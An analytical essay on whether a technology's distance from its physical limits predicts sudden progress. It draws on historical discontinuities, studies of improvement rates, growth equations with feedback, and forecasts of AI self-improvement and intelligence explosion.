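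Orbital speed follows from the mechanics Newton published in 1687, more than two centuries before the first aeroplane. Landauer's limit on erasing bits dates from 1961, but Feynman's later estimate applies to a more practical kind of switch. The table leaves out the Egyptian pyramids and the Cornish steam engines, which improved quickly for decades.

Headroom and suddenness are barely correlated in these cases. Computers had the most headroom but made no clear jump, while explosives had the next most and made by far the largest jump. Among aircraft, engines and skyscrapers, the order is roughly reversed, with skyscrapers having the least headroom and the biggest jump. If explosives stand for nuclear energy, the rank correlation between headroom and jump size is between −0.1 and 0.2, depending on whether computers or codes are ranked last by jump. Headroom doesn't predict the usual pace of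 improvement either. Explosives had about four million times more headroom than engines but improved far more slowly.

The size of a jump in years also depends heavily on how fast the technology was improving beforehand. If performance grows by a proportion g each year and one advance multiplies it by G, the advance is worth

ln G / ln(1 + g)

years of progress. The first nuclear bombs multiplied the power of explosives by about 2,250, which took thousands of years off a trend of 0.1% a year. Vacuum-tube computers were improving by 67% a year, so the same multiplication would have been worth only 15 years. A field that already improves quickly can make very large advances without ever producing a large discontinuity.

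### What the sudden cases share

Most of the jumps followed a new method that removed the constraint limiting performance. Fission released nuclear energy on demand, internal combustion engines needed no boiler, and jet engines needed no propeller. Turbo codes were a new method of calculation and required no new physics.

Money played a less consistent part. The Manhattan Project and Cold War air forces spent enormous sums, while turbo codes began with two professors and a computer simulation. Either the technical advance or the demand could come first. Physicists discovered fission before any government paid for a bomb, but air forces wanted faster aircraft before engineers had a jet engine. The role of theory also varied. Diesel started from Carnot's limit, whereas the Cornish engineers had no theory of why their changes saved coal.

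The same ingredients have not always produced a jump. Computer makers replaced tubes with transistors and spent heavily, yet efficiency stayed on its existing trend. Fusion researchers had a clear target, government money and an effective new machine, the tokamak. They improved the triple product quickly for 26 years but then stopped short of ignition. Measuring how often these ingredients fail requires a larger sample, because a list drawn only from successes leaves out the failures.

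### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

The largest collection of technological jumps is the one that AI Impacts assembled. It consists of 21 case studies covering 38 trends, although Grace counts 37 in the introduction to her account. Twenty of the trends contained at least one discontinuity of more than ten years, and 15 contained at least one of a hundred years or more. The researchers counted 88 discontinuities in all, which came from 63 events. Most of these departed from trends that were too short or too noisy to make the departure remarkable. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust:

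| Date | Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of a structure | about 9,000 |
| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | Size of a ship | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
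| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Span of a bridge | about 130 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Power of an explosive for its weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | R-7 missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| 1987 | Yttrium barium copper oxide | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

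Only nuclear weapons and the superconductor depended on a recently discovered physical effect. Four of the other jumps are records for crossing the Atlantic, where a faster technology beat an older one as soon as it could make the crossing.

The remaining four came largely from decisions to build on a much bigger scale. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles up, when the previous record known to AI Impacts was about one mile. It was inaccurate, carried a small payload and often needed new barrels, but its purpose was to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time without being worth building, in which case the headroom was already accessible but there was too little demand to use it.

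AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%. This is not the chance that an ordinary technology will make one. The researchers were looking for sudden inventions, and even offered a bounty for good suggestions. Suppose that only 5% of all technological trends contain a large, robust jump, but that such a trend is ten times as likely as any other to come to the researchers' attention. In every 1,000 trends, 50 would contain a jump and 950 would not. The 50 would carry as much weight in the sample as 500 ordinary trends, so jumps would appear in

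500 / (500 + 950) = 34%

of the sample. A true rate of 5% could therefore produce a result very close to the one AI Impacts obtained. The factor of ten is invented, and nobody knows the real one.

The 32% figure may be too low, because AI Impacts examined some trends over short periods and may have missed earlier jumps. Several of the 38 trends are also versions of the same record, for tall structures or for Atlantic crossings, so the sample contains less independent evidence than 38 separate trends would.

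The rate per year is more useful to a forecaster than the share of trends. On average, a trend in the sample had 0.001 large, robust jumps a year, or about a 1% chance per decade. The selection of trends inflated this rate, but even if it were accurate, a prediction that a particular technology would make a large jump in the next ten years would nearly always be wrong. Though rare, the jumps supplied 14% of all the progress in an average trend, and 38% in the trends that had at least one.

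Grace also noticed that jumps and accelerations tend to coincide. The improvement rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of these a sharp change came at the same time as a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Among the main cases, explosives improved much faster after 1945, but the record for skyscrapers has not risen since Burj Khalifa. An acceleration can also be clearer than the jump that begins it. AI Impacts did not count the argon flash lamps of 1943 as a robust jump in the intensity of artificial light, but growth in intensity rose from about half a percent a year to an average of 90% a year over the following 65 years, mostly through lasers.

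Discontinuities were most common in measures of a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. One likely reason is that a builder who wants a record can accept higher costs or less usefulness to get it. The *Great Eastern* was huge, but its holds were never full and it lost money for years, so it would have been a failure when measured by cost per ton carried.

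### Two cables under the Atlantic

The telegraph is an example of a technology that caused a jump because it was fast from the start. Until 1858, every message between Europe and North America went by ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures speed with a 140-character message, and finds that the first two working cables produced the jumps of 2,085 and 1,335 years.

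The first cable worked very poorly and failed completely after six weeks. It carried about six words an hour, so a message of 140 characters, or roughly 25 words, would have taken about four hours. That was still more than 40 times faster than the fastest ship. An electrical signal crosses the distance in a small fraction of a second, so nearly all of the four hours would have gone to making the letters distinguishable at the other end.

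Telegraphs had already worked on land for about two decades. The main obstacle to an ocean telegraph was making a cable that could survive on the ocean floor, and progress towards one could not appear in the message record until a cable worked. AI Impacts expected a narrow measure like this to be prone to jumps, because it excludes every system that cannot cross the ocean. An observer in 1850 who knew about land telegraphs could have predicted that a successful cable would produce a huge jump.

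Predicting the date would have been much harder. After the first cable failed, eight years passed before another worked. Grace attributes most of the delay to a lack of support, and the last year to a cable that broke and sank after the crew had laid more than a thousand miles. She thinks the American promoter Cyrus Field may have changed the date by years, since he led all five attempts and kept raising money when others had lost interest.

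Physics allowed an even larger gain. Light can cross 3,000 nautical miles in about a fiftieth of a second, roughly 30 million times faster than a ship that takes a week. This headroom was just as large in Columbus's time, so it would have misled anyone who used it to predict when the telegraph would arrive.

The jump in how fast short messages could cross the ocean also disappears in a broader measure. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplied the amount of data a system could send per second by the distance it could send it. This product grew fairly smoothly from 1840 to 2015, with no discontinuity of more than ten years. AI Impacts has since warned that the page contains uncorrected errors, but thinks the conclusion probably still holds.

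### The superconductors that passed a ceiling

Superconductors show that the supposed theoretical limit can itself be wrong. In the standard theory of 1957, vibrations in a crystal pull electrons together into pairs, which move without resistance. Physicists had to add further assumptions to this theory to derive a maximum temperature for superconductivity, and the maximum they derived was wrong.

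Marvin Cohen and Philip Anderson made the best-known attempt to set a limit on superconducting transition temperatures in 1972. They argued that a stable crystal can supply only limited attraction between electrons. *Vitaly Ginzburg and High Temperature Superconductivity* (2007) gives their limit as about 30 kelvin, while *Limits of Eliashberg Theory and Bounds for Superconducting Transition Temperature* (2021) gives it as 10–30 kelvin. William McMillan had predicted a maximum of 30–40 kelvin by a different method. According to *Dielectricity and Hard Phonons*, his limit reflected the properties of the materials he had studied, so a new kind of material could exceed it.

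Some physicists objected at the time. Three Soviet researchers had examined much the same argument two years before Cohen and Anderson, but an English translation appeared only later. Vitaly Ginzburg and his associates in Moscow also criticised the limit. *Upper limit for superconducting transition temperature in electron-phonon superconductors* (2025) reports that Cohen eventually accepted the objections but Anderson never did. By 1986, most physicists believed that the usual mechanism could not work above 30–40 kelvin.

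AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the first of the new ceramics, at 35 kelvin in 1986, 26 years ahead of the earlier trend, and the next, at 93 kelvin in 1987, 140 years ahead. Both figures assume that the record temperature had been rising linearly. If the earlier trend is instead treated as exponential, with growth of just under 3% a year since 1911, the 1986 ceramic was only about two years early and the 1987 one about 34. The 1987 advance is large against either trend, but it counts as a large discontinuity only against the linear one.

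The ceramics did not strictly refute Cohen and Anderson's limit, because electrons in the ceramics probably pair up by a different mechanism. Hydrogen-rich compounds are a better test. Sadovskii (2024) notes in *Upper limit for superconducting transition temperature in Eliashberg-McMillan theory* that most researchers explain them with an extension of the same theory of vibrations. These compounds superconduct at up to about 250 kelvin under enormous pressure, so the old limit failed even for the mechanism it was about.

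The highest temperature yet claimed for superconductivity is 298 kelvin (25 °C), in a compound of lanthanum, scandium and hydrogen at 260 gigapascals, about 2.6 million times atmospheric pressure. Song, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K*, measured zero resistance in two samples and found that magnetic fields lowered the transition temperature, as expected in a superconductor. The samples were only 10–20 micrometres across, too small to check whether they expelled a magnetic field, the other standard sign of superconductivity.

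At ordinary pressure, the records are much lower. A presentation at the US National Academies lists 23.2 kelvin in 1973, 93 in 1987, 133 in 1993 and 151 in 2026. Researchers in Houston set the latest record by squeezing a ceramic and then releasing the pressure quickly, which preserved some of the pressure's effect. *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature* (Dumé, 2026) reports that the new state lasted at least three days at 77 kelvin. AI Impacts calculates that progress sped up from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin a year with the ceramics of 1987. But the acceleration lasted about six years. The record at ordinary pressure then stayed at 133 kelvin from 1993 until 2026, and the rise to 151 averages about half a kelvin a year over that period, close to the pace before 1987.

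Theorists have since proposed a new ceiling for superconductors that rely on vibrations. *What is the maximum critical temperature of conventional superconductors at ambient pressure?*, from the Spanish research centre CFM, describes calculations on 20,000 metals that suggest a maximum of 100–120 kelvin at ordinary pressure. Fast vibrations and a strong pull on the electrons each raise the critical temperature, but materials rarely have both. This estimate covers far more materials than McMillan's did, but it applies only to this mechanism at ordinary pressure, and a ceramic has already exceeded it.

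### Steps and waits

Two studies in economics and management cover more technologies than the six main cases and select them differently. Both examine the path that improvement usually takes. A popular view is that it follows an S-curve, in which performance rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the technology matures.

In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues tested this idea on 25 technologies from six markets: lighting, printers, monitors, computer memory, data transfer and car batteries. For each year, they recorded the performance of the best commercial product on the measure that mattered most to buyers, such as lumens per watt for lamps, which gave them 804 technology-years of data. They then hid the last five years of each series and compared how well nine models predicted them. Three of the models produce S-curves,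 and another assumes constant exponential growth.

Their own model, Step And Wait, instead assumes that performance stays flat for a while and then rises abruptly. It estimates each technology's typical wait and step from that technology's history and the histories of the others. It predicted the hidden years better than the traditional S-curve models. The researchers also found that Moore's law, in the sense of a constant growth rate, did not hold for every technology even within a single market.

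This is good evidence against fitting one smooth S-curve to a technology and using it to predict the technology's future. It is weaker evidence for sudden progress, because any series of best products is flat between new products, and the researchers counted every improvement as a step, however small. A step can also be large without being a discontinuity. If a technology improves in steps of 50% every eight years, its average growth is about 5% a year, and each step arrives roughly on trend. AI Impacts' method would score such steps at around zero.

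Sood and colleagues allowed the size of steps and the length of waits to depend on when the technology first appeared, whether it entered its market early or late, how many technologies competed with it, how many steps it had already made and how long its past waits had been. Newer technologies improved faster. Technologies with more competitors tended to have smaller steps and longer waits, perhaps because the competitors divided the available money and researchers. Technologies with long past waits tended to keep making large steps.

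### Predicting improvement from patents

A second study covers nearly every technology with American patents. In *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) sorted about five million patents from 1976 to 2015 into 1,757 groups, each with a common function and body of knowledge, and estimated how fast performance improves in each. The slowest was mechanical hair and wrinkle removal, at 1.9% a year, and the fastest was network management for client-server software, at 228.8%. Most of the fastest groups were in software.

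The estimates rest on how central a group's patents are in the network of citations. A central patent lies on many of the paths that connect earlier inventions to later ones. The researchers compare each patent's score with its score in randomly rearranged networks, which puts old and new patents on the same footing. If X is the average centrality of a group on a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated improvement rate is

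K = e^(6.22X − 4.97),

apart from a small statistical correction. With X at 0.25, K is about 3% a year. At 0.5 it is 15%, and at 0.75 it is 73%. A rise of 0.11 in X therefore doubles the estimated rate.

Singh and colleagues fitted this formula to the 30 technologies for which they had performance measurements. Earlier work with a similar measure had found a correlation of 0.8 between centrality and the logarithm of the improvement rate, so centrality accounted for nearly two thirds of the variation. This is probably because technologies at the centre of the network can make use of advances in many others. The number of patents in a group was a poor predictor of its improvement rate.

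The 1,757 rates are predictions, and nobody has measured performance over time for most of the technologies. This matters most for software, where almost no such measurements exist and the formula predicts the highest rates. The 30 measured technologies cover less than 15% of the patents.

The two studies also disagree about the shape of progress. Singh and colleagues argue that each technology improves at a roughly constant percentage in the long run, with random deviations, and that S-curves appear only over short stretches. Sood and colleagues found that constant growth predicted poorly. Part of the difference may come from the time span, since a series can be jagged over five years and fairly straight on a logarithmic scale over fifty. Even so, the main cases do not fit a constant rate very well. Computers improved more slowly after 2000, and aircraft speed grew by a shrinking percentage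 for decades, then stopped growing.

### What six cases can support

None of these studies tests whether distance from a physical limit affects the pace of progress. Singh and colleagues used centrality as their only predictor. Sood and colleagues examined five factors, but not the room left for improvement, and AI Impacts sorted its trends by the type of measure.

Such a test would be difficult because many useful measures have no agreed ceiling. Lamps have one, since no light source can exceed 683 lumens per watt, and chemistry limits the energy a battery can hold. But a printer's dots per square inch have no obvious practical limit. A researcher would also have to separate the effect of headroom from the effects of age and spending, because young technologies often have eager investors and easy problems still to solve as well as room to improve.

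The six main cases cannot fill this gap. Two of them, nuclear energy and building height, include an event on AI Impacts' list of large, robust jumps. If the six were a random sample of technologies, the 95% confidence interval for the share of technologies with such a jump would run from about 4% to 78%. But the sample is not random, because it includes only technologies important enough for physicists and engineers to have worked out a limit. The near-zero correlation between headroom and jumps also does not prove that the two are unrelated. With six cases, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to rule out chance, so even a fairly strong relationship could go unnoticed.

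A few cases can still disprove a universal claim, such as that headroom alone is enough to produce a jump within a few decades. The tallest structures stayed almost the same height for nearly four thousand years after the Great Pyramid, although the theoretical limit for limestone was about 14 times higher.

Comparing different periods in a single technology's history does not depend on how the sample was chosen. The advances in explosives and codes both came late in a long period when headroom was constant or falling, so headroom cannot explain their timing.

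## When headroom affects speed: growth equations with and without feedback

The historical record does not settle whether headroom affects how fast a technology improves. Growth equations can show what would have to be true of a technology for a higher ceiling to make it improve faster.

### Three equations without feedback

Suppose a technology's performance, P, is 1, its ceiling, L, is 100, and P is improving by about 5% a year. The ceiling then rises to 10,000 while everything else stays the same. If P gains dP/dt units per year, its growth rate is dP/dt divided by P.

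In *logistic* growth,

dP/dt = rP(1 − P/L).

The bracket is the share of the ceiling still unused. If r is 5%, growth starts at 5% × 0.99, or 4.95%, and the higher ceiling raises this only to 5.00%. A ceiling hardly slows a technology that has reached only 1% of it, so raising the ceiling makes almost no difference to growth at that point.

In *Gompertz* growth, named after a nineteenth-century actuary,

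dP/dt = kP ln(L/P).

Here the growth rate is proportional to the number of orders of magnitude left below the ceiling. The higher ceiling increases that number from two to four, so growth doubles from 5% to 10% a year.

In *catch-up* growth,

dP/dt = c(L − P).

What matters now is the gap in units, which widens from 99 to 9,999. Growth therefore rises 101-fold, from 5% to 505% a year.

| Equation | Starting growth, L = 100 | Starting growth, L = 10,000 | Years to reach P = 50, L = 100 | Years to reach P = 50, L = 10,000 |
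|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 4.95% | 5.00% | 92 | 78 |
| Gompertz | 5% | 10% | 174 | 51 |
| Catch-up | 5% | 505% | 1,353 | 10 |

The energy efficiency of computers gives a rough test of the three equations because the headroom shrank so much, from about 3 × 10¹⁸ in 1946 to about 10⁸ in 2000. In 1946, vacuum-tube machines were improving by 67% a year. Starting from that rate, logistic growth would still have been 67% a year in 2000. Gompertz growth would have slowed to 36% by 1985 and 25% by 2000, and catch-up growth would have practically stopped by 1985. Personal computers actually averaged 58% a year between 1975 and 2009, while growth for computers in general fell to 31% a year after 2000. The logistic equation gives no slowdown, while the Gompertz equation comes fairly close to the later rate but puts much of the slowdown decades too early.

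The results in the table also depend on holding r, k and c constant when the ceiling moves. Suppose that physicists recalculate the ceiling and find that it was 10,000 all along. The technology is still growing by 5% a year, so a forecaster who uses the Gompertz equation has to halve k. Only the forecast for later growth changes. At P = 50, for example, it becomes 2.9% a year instead of 0.75%. A higher ceiling can raise today's growth rate only if something else has changed too, such as engineers having a new method to exploit.

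### Copying a design and approaching a limit

The catch-up equation suits a producer copying something that already exists. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, used it to describe how new techniques spread, and in their version c rises with education. One of their examples was American agriculture, where better-educated farmers adopted innovations sooner because they could judge the advice in farm journals and government bulletins.

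They called L the "theoretical level" of technology, but they did not mean a physical limit. They meant the level that producers would reach if every known technique spread instantly. This level grows at a steady rate, λ, as inventors add to it. In the long run, technology in use grows at the same rate and trails behind by a constant gap:

(L − P)/P = λ/c.

If known techniques improve by 2% a year and c is 10% a year, the gap settles at 20%. A sudden rise in L causes a burst of growth, which fades as the gap closes.

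A wide gap speeds up copying because other people have already invented the techniques. A wide gap to a physical limit doesn't have this effect, because the techniques for closing it may not exist yet. In 1940 explosives had a headroom of about 40 million and were improving by 0.1% a year. For the catch-up equation to fit, c would have to be 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ a year, and closing half the gap would take 28 billion years, twice the age of the universe. This makes no sense as a speed of copying, because there was no atomic bomb to copy until 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first in 1949, using plans that its spies had obtained from the Manhattan Project.

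A physical limit most resembles an existing design when someone has already shown that a method works and it only needs to be applied. This was true of the Atlantic telegraph in 1850, because telegraphs already worked on land. Shannon's limit is a harder case, because he proved that good codes existed but gave no practical way to decode them.

Even among countries copying existing techniques, a bigger gap does not always mean faster growth. Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared the catch-up equation with a logistic version, in which a distant leader's techniques are harder to adopt. The logistic version better fit productivity data from 84 countries for 1960 to 1995. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 for its productivity to grow as fast as that of the United States. Of the 27 countries below this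 threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. Countries with little schooling often had other problems, so education may not be the whole explanation.

### Adding feedback

None of these equations includes a feedback loop. A simple one that can is

dP/dt = 0.05Pᵃ,

with growth stopping when P reaches L. The growth rate is 0.05 × Pᵃ⁻¹, so it rises with P if a is above 1 and falls if a is below 1.

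| a | Growth at P = 1 | Growth at P = 100 | Growth at P = 10,000 | Years to reach 100 | Years to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 151 | 531 |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 92 | 184 |
| 1.2 | 5% | 12.6% | 31.5% | 60 | 84 |

In this equation, headroom determines how long an acceleration can last, but not whether one begins. Raising the ceiling leaves the starting rate at 5% in every row. If a is 1.2, the higher ceiling lets the acceleration run for another 24 years, during which P rises a further hundredfold. If a is 0.8, it only allows a longer slowdown.

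Growth would probably not stop so abruptly. Multiplying the right-hand side by the logistic factor, 1 − P/L, slows it gradually. If a is 1.2, the growth rate then peaks when P is one sixth of the ceiling, at 7.3% a year if L is 100 and 18.4% if L is 10,000. Past that point the growth rate can only fall in this version, so a technology needs some headroom to accelerate.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

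Economists call *a* the elasticity of improvement with respect to performance, meaning the percentage by which yearly improvement rises when performance rises by 1% and outside inputs such as staff and money stay constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in those inputs, and shows that it requires a total elasticity above one. At exactly one, growth is exponential. Below one, the growth rate falls unless staff or money keep increasing.

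The total must include every route by which performance affects further improvement. The elasticities along each route multiply, and the routes add up. Suppose that a 1% improvement in chips directly raises the yearly improvement in chips by 0.8%. It also makes design software 0.5% better, and each 1% improvement in the software speeds up chip design by 0.6%. The total is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1, so progress accelerates, although neither route would be enough alone.

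A high total may not last. If two steps in a process each use half the energy, cutting one step's energy use to zero only doubles the efficiency of the whole process. Progress on the easier step therefore eventually stops raising overall efficiency, and the elasticity falls. Cunningham and colleagues expect that such bottlenecks, and components with low performance limits, could end a burst of growth early.

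In the industries with good data, the elasticity is usually well below one. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues describes this with the equation

growth rate = αSP^(−β),

where S is the number of researchers, α is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Multiplying both sides by P shows that the elasticity is 1 − β. They estimated β by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the growth rate of the technology. For chips, this is about 7% divided by 35%, or 0.2.

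| Field | β | Elasticity (1 − β) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Soybean yields | 3.8 to 6.3 | −5.3 to −2.8 |
| Wheat yields | 3.7 to 6.8 | −5.8 to −2.7 |
| Cotton yields | −0.9 to 2.5 | −1.5 to 1.9 |
| Whole US economy | 3.4 | −2.4 |

Only one of the two estimates for cotton is above the threshold. Chips are in the same position as the first row of the feedback table, where a is 0.8. With a fixed number of researchers, chip improvement would have slowed as chips got better. It stayed fast for decades because the industry kept hiring more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation for AI is also below the threshold, although the feedback loop seems to be getting stronger.

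Some economists dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. Marginal Revolution's *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025) describes a study of American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 which found that the returns to research had risen sharply. The study attributes slow productivity growth to stronger competition and faster obsolescence, which make firms' discoveries lose value sooner. If this is right, the figures above may exaggerate how much harder research has become. But the study measures how a firm's research affects its output, not how past progress affects later progress, so it does not show that any industry's elasticity exceeds one.

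Headroom could affect the start of an acceleration if research gets harder as the ceiling comes closer. In Bloom and colleagues' equation, the difficulty depends on how far the technology has come, and the ceiling plays no part. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, instead makes it depend on how far there is left to go. An acceleration starts in his model when

(strength of feedback) × (remaining distance)/β

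is greater than one, with β again measuring how sharply research gets harder and the distance measured on a logarithmic scale. Raising the ceiling from 100 to 10,000 doubles the distance from P = 1. A ratio of 0.7 would become 1.4, and an acceleration would begin. Burtsev chose this formula for difficulty as an assumption, and no direct measurements yet support particular values for it. The disagreement between the two models is about why ideas get harder to find, and a series of performance records alone can seldom settle that.

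### How long the loop takes

With a at 1.2 and no ceiling, P grows to infinity after exactly 100 years, so its curve on a chart approaches a vertical line, or asymptote. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this result depends on treating the feedback as instantaneous. Real feedback takes time. If a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker, the howl rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. Ord calls the time needed to go round a feedback loop once its *generation time*.

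If each improvement takes five years to affect the next one, P rises every five years by 5 × 0.05 × P^1.2. After 100 years, or 20 rounds, it has reached about 2,400. Its growth is still accelerating, but it passes 10,000 only in year 110, compared with year 84 in the continuous version. However strong the feedback is, P cannot become infinite by any given date, because a fixed generation time allows only a finite number of rounds before then and each round adds a finite amount.

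Growth towards a vertical asymptote therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period. Rounds that take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4 and so on add up to 2 years, but if they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit and there is no asymptote. The gains can get smaller each round, provided that their sum has no limit.

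In a 1985 example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, computers do all the research needed to double their own speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The faster machines finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. In practice, building a new generation of chips takes some minimum time however fast the designers think. Ord considers it highly unlikely that generation times could come arbitrarily close to zero, and points out that one loop in the process, designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, takes decades.

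The acceleration may end well below the technology's performance limit if the generation time reaches its minimum first. If each round still multiplies performance by the same factor, growth becomes exponential again, at a faster rate than before, and slows only as the technology nears its limit. Headroom therefore limits how long an acceleration can last, but a minimum generation time may end it sooner.

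### Forecasting with S-curves

Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, popularised the use of physical limits in business forecasting in a 1986 book. He plotted the S-curve against research effort rather than time, and had it level off at the physical limit. A manager who knew the limit could judge when to stop improving an old technology and invest in one with a higher limit. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides on Foster's curve give the examples of sailing ships, limited by wind power, and copper wire, limited in how much it can transmit. They also include a warning that the curve is "not a magic forecasting tool".

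One attraction of Foster's approach is that it takes L from physics, since L can rarely be estimated from early data. In the logistic example, the curves for ceilings of 100 and 10,000 differ by less than 2% after 20 years and by 6% after 40. A forecaster would not know r either. If r is 5% for the lower ceiling and 4.85% for the higher one, the curves meet at year 40 and are never more than 1.5% apart before then, so small errors in the records would hide a hundredfold difference in the ceiling. Ord likewise notes that the term that eventually halts growth starts out very small.

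Even after growth has slowed measurably, the estimated ceiling depends on the choice of equation. For example, if a technology grew by 5% a year at P = 1 and by 4% a year at P = 5, its ceiling would be 21 under the logistic equation and 3,125 under the Gompertz equation. The feedback equation with a = 0.86 would fit the same two observations with no ceiling.

Taking L from physics avoids this problem, but actual performance may level off at a different limit. The aircraft speed record rose from 822 mph in 1955 to 2,070 mph in 1965. A logistic curve drawn through those two records, with orbital speed as L, gives about 8,800 mph for 1985. The record that year was still the SR-71's 2,193 mph.

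## The argument from headroom in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters who expect AI to improve very quickly often start from how far the human brain falls short of what physics allows. Most also include a feedback loop, in which AI does the research that improves AI. According to the growth equations above, such a loop would affect the pace of improvement far more than the physical limit would. Economists have recently begun to estimate how strong the loop is.

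### Why the brain is not the limit

Luke Muehlhauser (2011), in *Plenty of Room Above Us*, described the human level of intelligence as an accident of evolution. Neurons are slow, for example, and a baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal. He listed several ways in which machines could do better:

- Nerve fibres carry signals at 75 metres per second or less, and a machine could send them about four million times as fast.
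- A brain can perform only about a hundred steps in a row in a rapid calculation.
- A computer can be as large as a building or a city.
- People can hardly inspect or edit their own thinking, but machines can edit theirs.

The speed of light is four million times 75 metres per second. This figure, like the headroom of 300,000 for an aeroplane, is correct but of little use for predicting what anyone will build.

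Muehlhauser concluded that the human level is a "minor pit stop", far below what physics allows. His only claim about speed is a remark he quotes from the writer Vernor Vinge, that computers will be as smart as humans "only briefly". The list does not support this, because a machine could have enormous room to improve and still take a century to use it. He also argues that the gap between Einstein and a village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between a village idiot and a mouse. If so, an AI that improved steadily would soon cross the human range. This argument does not depend on headroom, because it would hold equally if the ceiling were just above Einstein.

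Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) give a more concrete figure in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of AI. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Suppose that doing the work of one neural signal takes a thousand switches in a row. A machine could then think

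10⁹ / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

times as fast as a person. They offer this as an illustration of what physics allows and not as a forecast. The transistors already exist, so the binding constraint is knowing what to compute with them.

Thinking quickly also doesn't guarantee improving quickly. At 10,000 times human speed, a year's thinking takes 53 minutes. But if a tenth of the time in a research project is spent waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thinking can only make the project ten times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares add that small advantages "can compound extremely quickly", but they do not estimate how strong this feedback would be.

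### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, had already treated feedback as the main issue. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than any person at designing machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky thought this depended on the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a system gains in intelligence by working on its own improvement. He compared these returns to k, the number of further fissions that each fission causes in a pile of uranium, and described three possibilities:

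| Value of k | Argument | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Each further gain takes exponentially more computing | A fizzle |
| Slightly above 1 | AI joins a world economy that already grows exponentially | Gradually faster growth |
| Far above 1 | AI can improve its own hardware and basic algorithms, which people never could | An explosion |

Suppose that w units of work improve a system by ln w units. A million units of work then yield a gain of 13.8. If the system adds those 13.8 units to its next million units of work, the gain rises by only about 0.00001. The improvement would fizzle in this way even if there were no upper limit on performance.

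As evidence for an intelligence explosion, he pointed to human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the previous comparable step, so gains in intelligence may not become exponentially harder. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". Some steps may also be easier or harder for engineers than they were for evolution.

Yudkowsky's account of Fermi's pile shows how much the timing of feedback matters. In December 1942 the neutron multiplication factor, k, was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases almost instantly, had given the same k on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky compares an AI that can improve itself without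 waiting for new chip factories to this faster reaction.

Yudkowsky also objected to forecasting AI by analogy with past events, and wanted researchers to study the underlying causes instead. Someone who had extrapolated Fermi's neutron counts without understanding uranium might have caused a disaster. This is a fair warning against treating the history of engines or skyscrapers as proof that AI will advance gradually. But that history is evidence against inferring the speed of progress from headroom alone, which Yudkowsky did not do.

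### Twelve orders of magnitude in software

The most explicit estimate of AI's headroom comes from Forethought, in the research note from March 2025 that also estimated the limits of chips. It measures progress in *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the software. If better software can train an equally capable system with a tenth of the computing, effective compute has risen tenfold. The estimate for software has four steps:

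1. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, which is roughly 10¹⁵ a second for 30 years.
2. Training GPT-6, then a hypothetical successor to OpenAI's GPT-4, would take 10²⁹ operations if the increase from GPT-4 matched the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
3. If each of those operations were as useful as one in a brain, GPT-6 would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person. Matching the brain would therefore gain 5 orders of magnitude.
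4. Learning could become another 4–10 orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain's, for a total of 9–15. The midpoint is 12.

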